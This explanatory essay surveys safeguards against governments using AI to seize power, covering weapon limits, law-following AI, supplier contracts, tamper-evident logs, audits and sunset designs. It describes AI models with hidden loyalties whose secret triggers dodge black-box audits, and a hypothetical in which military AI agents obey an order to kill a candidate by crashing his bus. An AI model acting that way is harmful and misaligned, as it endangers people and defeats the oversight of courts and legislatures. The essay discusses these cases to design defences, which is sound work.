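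By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people at the Pentagon had used its AI platform, and they had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The platform speeds up staff work but is still far from replacing commanders, so governments have some time to decide how such systems should behave.

### Rules for the military, intelligence and police

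Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, wants legislatures to set rules for the most sensitive government uses of AI. Its proposals mostly concern the United States.

Only a Pentagon directive governs the military's autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorize its use, and confining weapons to a set area. A limit on each commander would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. If nobody could direct more than 100 armed drones and a coup needed 2,000, the plotters would have to recruit twenty commanders. Forethought also wants rules for general-purpose models, which could one day run large cyberattacks or command battalions.

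Limiting how intelligence agencies use AI mainly requires updating surveillance law. Agencies might need a warrant to collect some personal information themselves, but they can buy it from data brokers. This loophole matters more when AI can combine the purchased data into a profile of every citizen.

For policing, Forethought relies mostly on requirements that would cover all government AI. An executive order already requires these systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would put a refined version of that requirement into statute. It also wants government AI to follow the law, or at least to refuse to help anyone undermine the constitutional order.

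Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, which gives supporters a regular chance to add limits on AI use. Forethought also recommends planning now for any future government-run AI project, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. A good plan would include outside audits, expiry dates and a way to stop one company from controlling everything.

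### AI that refuses illegal orders

A law-following AI system refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *Law-Following AI* contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its master too much. In one of the article's scenarios, a president in a tight election race secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, an order that a law-following system would refuse. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

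Frontier models can read statutes and court decisions, so programmers wouldn't need to translate the law into code. Anthropic and OpenAI already instruct their models to comply with the law, though the article found it unclear how well the models comply. The article proposes that governments test whether a system follows the law before using it in a sensitive role. Congress could also make official acts void if an untested system carried them out.

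The main difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. An AI system that relied on its own reading might reach odd conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. It could also follow the government's lawyers, but an American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. A system that accepted those interpretations would refuse only what the president's own administration had already called illegal. The article leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require government AI to reject the president's interpretation.

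Emergencies make this harder because they can change the law. Turkey's decrees after the 2016 coup attempt had the force of law, so a law-following system would probably have carried out the mass dismissals they ordered. Such a system might have done better in South Korea, where the constitution lets martial law restrict the press and the courts but not the legislature. If told to keep legislators out of their building, it would have had clear grounds to refuse. A short list of acts that no emergency can authorize, such as stopping a legislature from meeting, would leave less to interpretation. The article concedes that in an autocracy, law-following AI could become a tool of repression.

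O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI without reaching much agreement. They did not settle how strictly a system should obey the law, or whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. But few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI less than it deters human officials, which is a good reason to apply the idea to governments first.

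### Contracts and competing suppliers

A company can use its contracts to limit what a government does with its models. Anthropic tried this, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in response. By September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The switch was not easy, and in late October *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

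OpenAI chose to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes". The company claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons will keep binding the Pentagon even if the government changes them. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld argue convincingly that the published wording doesn't achieve this. They cite a couple who were injured on a railway in 1871 and received free passes for life as a settlement. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour theirs. A contract for lawful uses similarly covers whatever is lawful at the time of use, and the Pentagon writes many of the relevant policies itself. OpenAI later added a firmer clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, though it too refers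 to "applicable laws".

OpenAI's technical controls may be a stronger safeguard than its written terms. The company runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, so it could notice and block a forbidden use. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a leader acting alone could not remove terms of service that are technically enforced. But under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, a company may need the government's permission to use such controls.

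Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, partly to guard against hidden loyalties. The Pentagon has eight suppliers for its classified networks, though its stated aim is to avoid dependence on one vendor. If each supplier's system has an independent 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, a force with one supplier has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. With four suppliers that each equip a quarter of the force, the chance that at least half is compromised falls to 1.4%, but the chance that at least a quarter is compromised rises to 19%. A quarter might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

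Having more suppliers also makes it easier for a government to find one that will obey. If each of eight companies had an independent 70% chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 6%. Using several suppliers therefore protects better against a disloyal company than against a lawless president, unless the law requires every supplier's system to refuse the same orders.

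### Records and audits

Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be equipped to examine these systems. Forethought says such oversight is "currently not in place". Companies can't easily provide it themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to retain data.

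Engineers can make logs hard to falsify by including in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry would then invalidate all the later fingerprints. If a court received the latest fingerprint every day, officials could not secretly change entries from earlier days. They could still run a system with logging turned off, so auditors would have to check that every system was recording. A president might also search the logs for disloyal officials, which is a reason to let a court control access.

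A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Because the reports would go to the Pentagon, the bill would help the government oversee companies but wouldn't add any oversight of the government itself.

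Audits for hidden loyalties are difficult because a model may behave normally until it encounters a secret trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, auditors would have 10²⁰ sequences to try. A narrow loyalty can escape testers who see only a model's answers, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the model itself, its training data and the code used to train it. Auditors would need the developer's consent or a law requiring access, and for a classified model they would also need the government's consent.

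### Monitoring computers instead of people

The chips used for frontier models are relatively easy to track, so a government could inspect large data centres without reading what individuals ask their AI systems. Ideally, its inspectors would use privacy-preserving verification, which is meant to confirm that a site follows a rule without revealing its customers' data.

Site inspections work well for enforcing rules about training or running very large models. They would not catch someone planning an attack with an approved model, or with a small model on a home computer. After an attack by one person, officials would want to monitor users, and lawmakers would face great pressure to expand a law that covered only large sites.

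*Law-Following AI* suggests that engineers might design chips that refuse to run AI agents without a certificate that they follow the law. It compares this to the way iPhone hardware lets Apple decide which apps people can install. Such chips could enforce a rule without reading anyone's messages, but whoever issued the certificates could deny them to the opposition, so the power to certify would need the same limits as a shutdown order.

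### Emergency systems that end automatically

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat advanced AI as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and companies. They argue that emergency AI systems, such as contact-tracing apps and expanded predictive policing, can make exceptional powers routine if the systems outlast the crisis. They suggest, without working out the details, safeguards such as sunset clauses that automatically end the systems, independent review boards that can revoke authorization, and compulsory public reports.

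An ordinary sunset clause ends a legal power, but the system behind it may keep running, as section 702 surveillance did after its law lapsed in June 2026. An emergency system could instead be designed to stop unless a court or legislature issued a new digital key every month. Officials who controlled the servers might remove this requirement, so the design would work best if an outside body ran an essential part of the system.

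A president may be able to disable a review board by dismissing its members. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the NSA's phone records programme nearly useless, and left it without a quorum. A board without a quorum can't vote to stop an AI system, but if the system needed the board's approval to continue, it would shut down when the board could no longer vote.

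### What a government could remove in a crisis

| Safeguard | Who must agree | In practice by late 2026 | Could a determined government remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Pentagon for a directive, Congress for a law | Directive only | Yes, if it is only a directive |
| Law-following AI | Developers, and legislators to make it compulsory | Companies' own instructions to models | Yes, by retraining or replacing the model |
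| Contract limits | Company and government | Yes | Yes, by changing the law or the supplier |
| Several suppliers | Government and suppliers | Yes, at the Pentagon | Yes, but switching takes time |
| Logs open to courts and Congress | Congress, and the president unless overridden | Proposed | It could stop logging, but outsiders might notice |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developer, and government if classified | Proposed | Yes, by denying auditors access |
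| Checks limited to large computing sites | Legislators | Proposed | It would more likely widen them to cover users |
| Automatic endings and review boards | Legislators | Proposed for AI | Harder if outsiders hold the keys |

A president with a loyal AI army could override everything in the table. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but they think leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Safeguards can also defeat a power grab by delaying it. South Korea's legislators needed less than three hours to vote down martial law. The Pentagon was still moving classified work off Anthropic's models more than six months after it blacklisted the company. A safeguard that was in place before the crisis and took even a week to remove could give a legislature time to meet.
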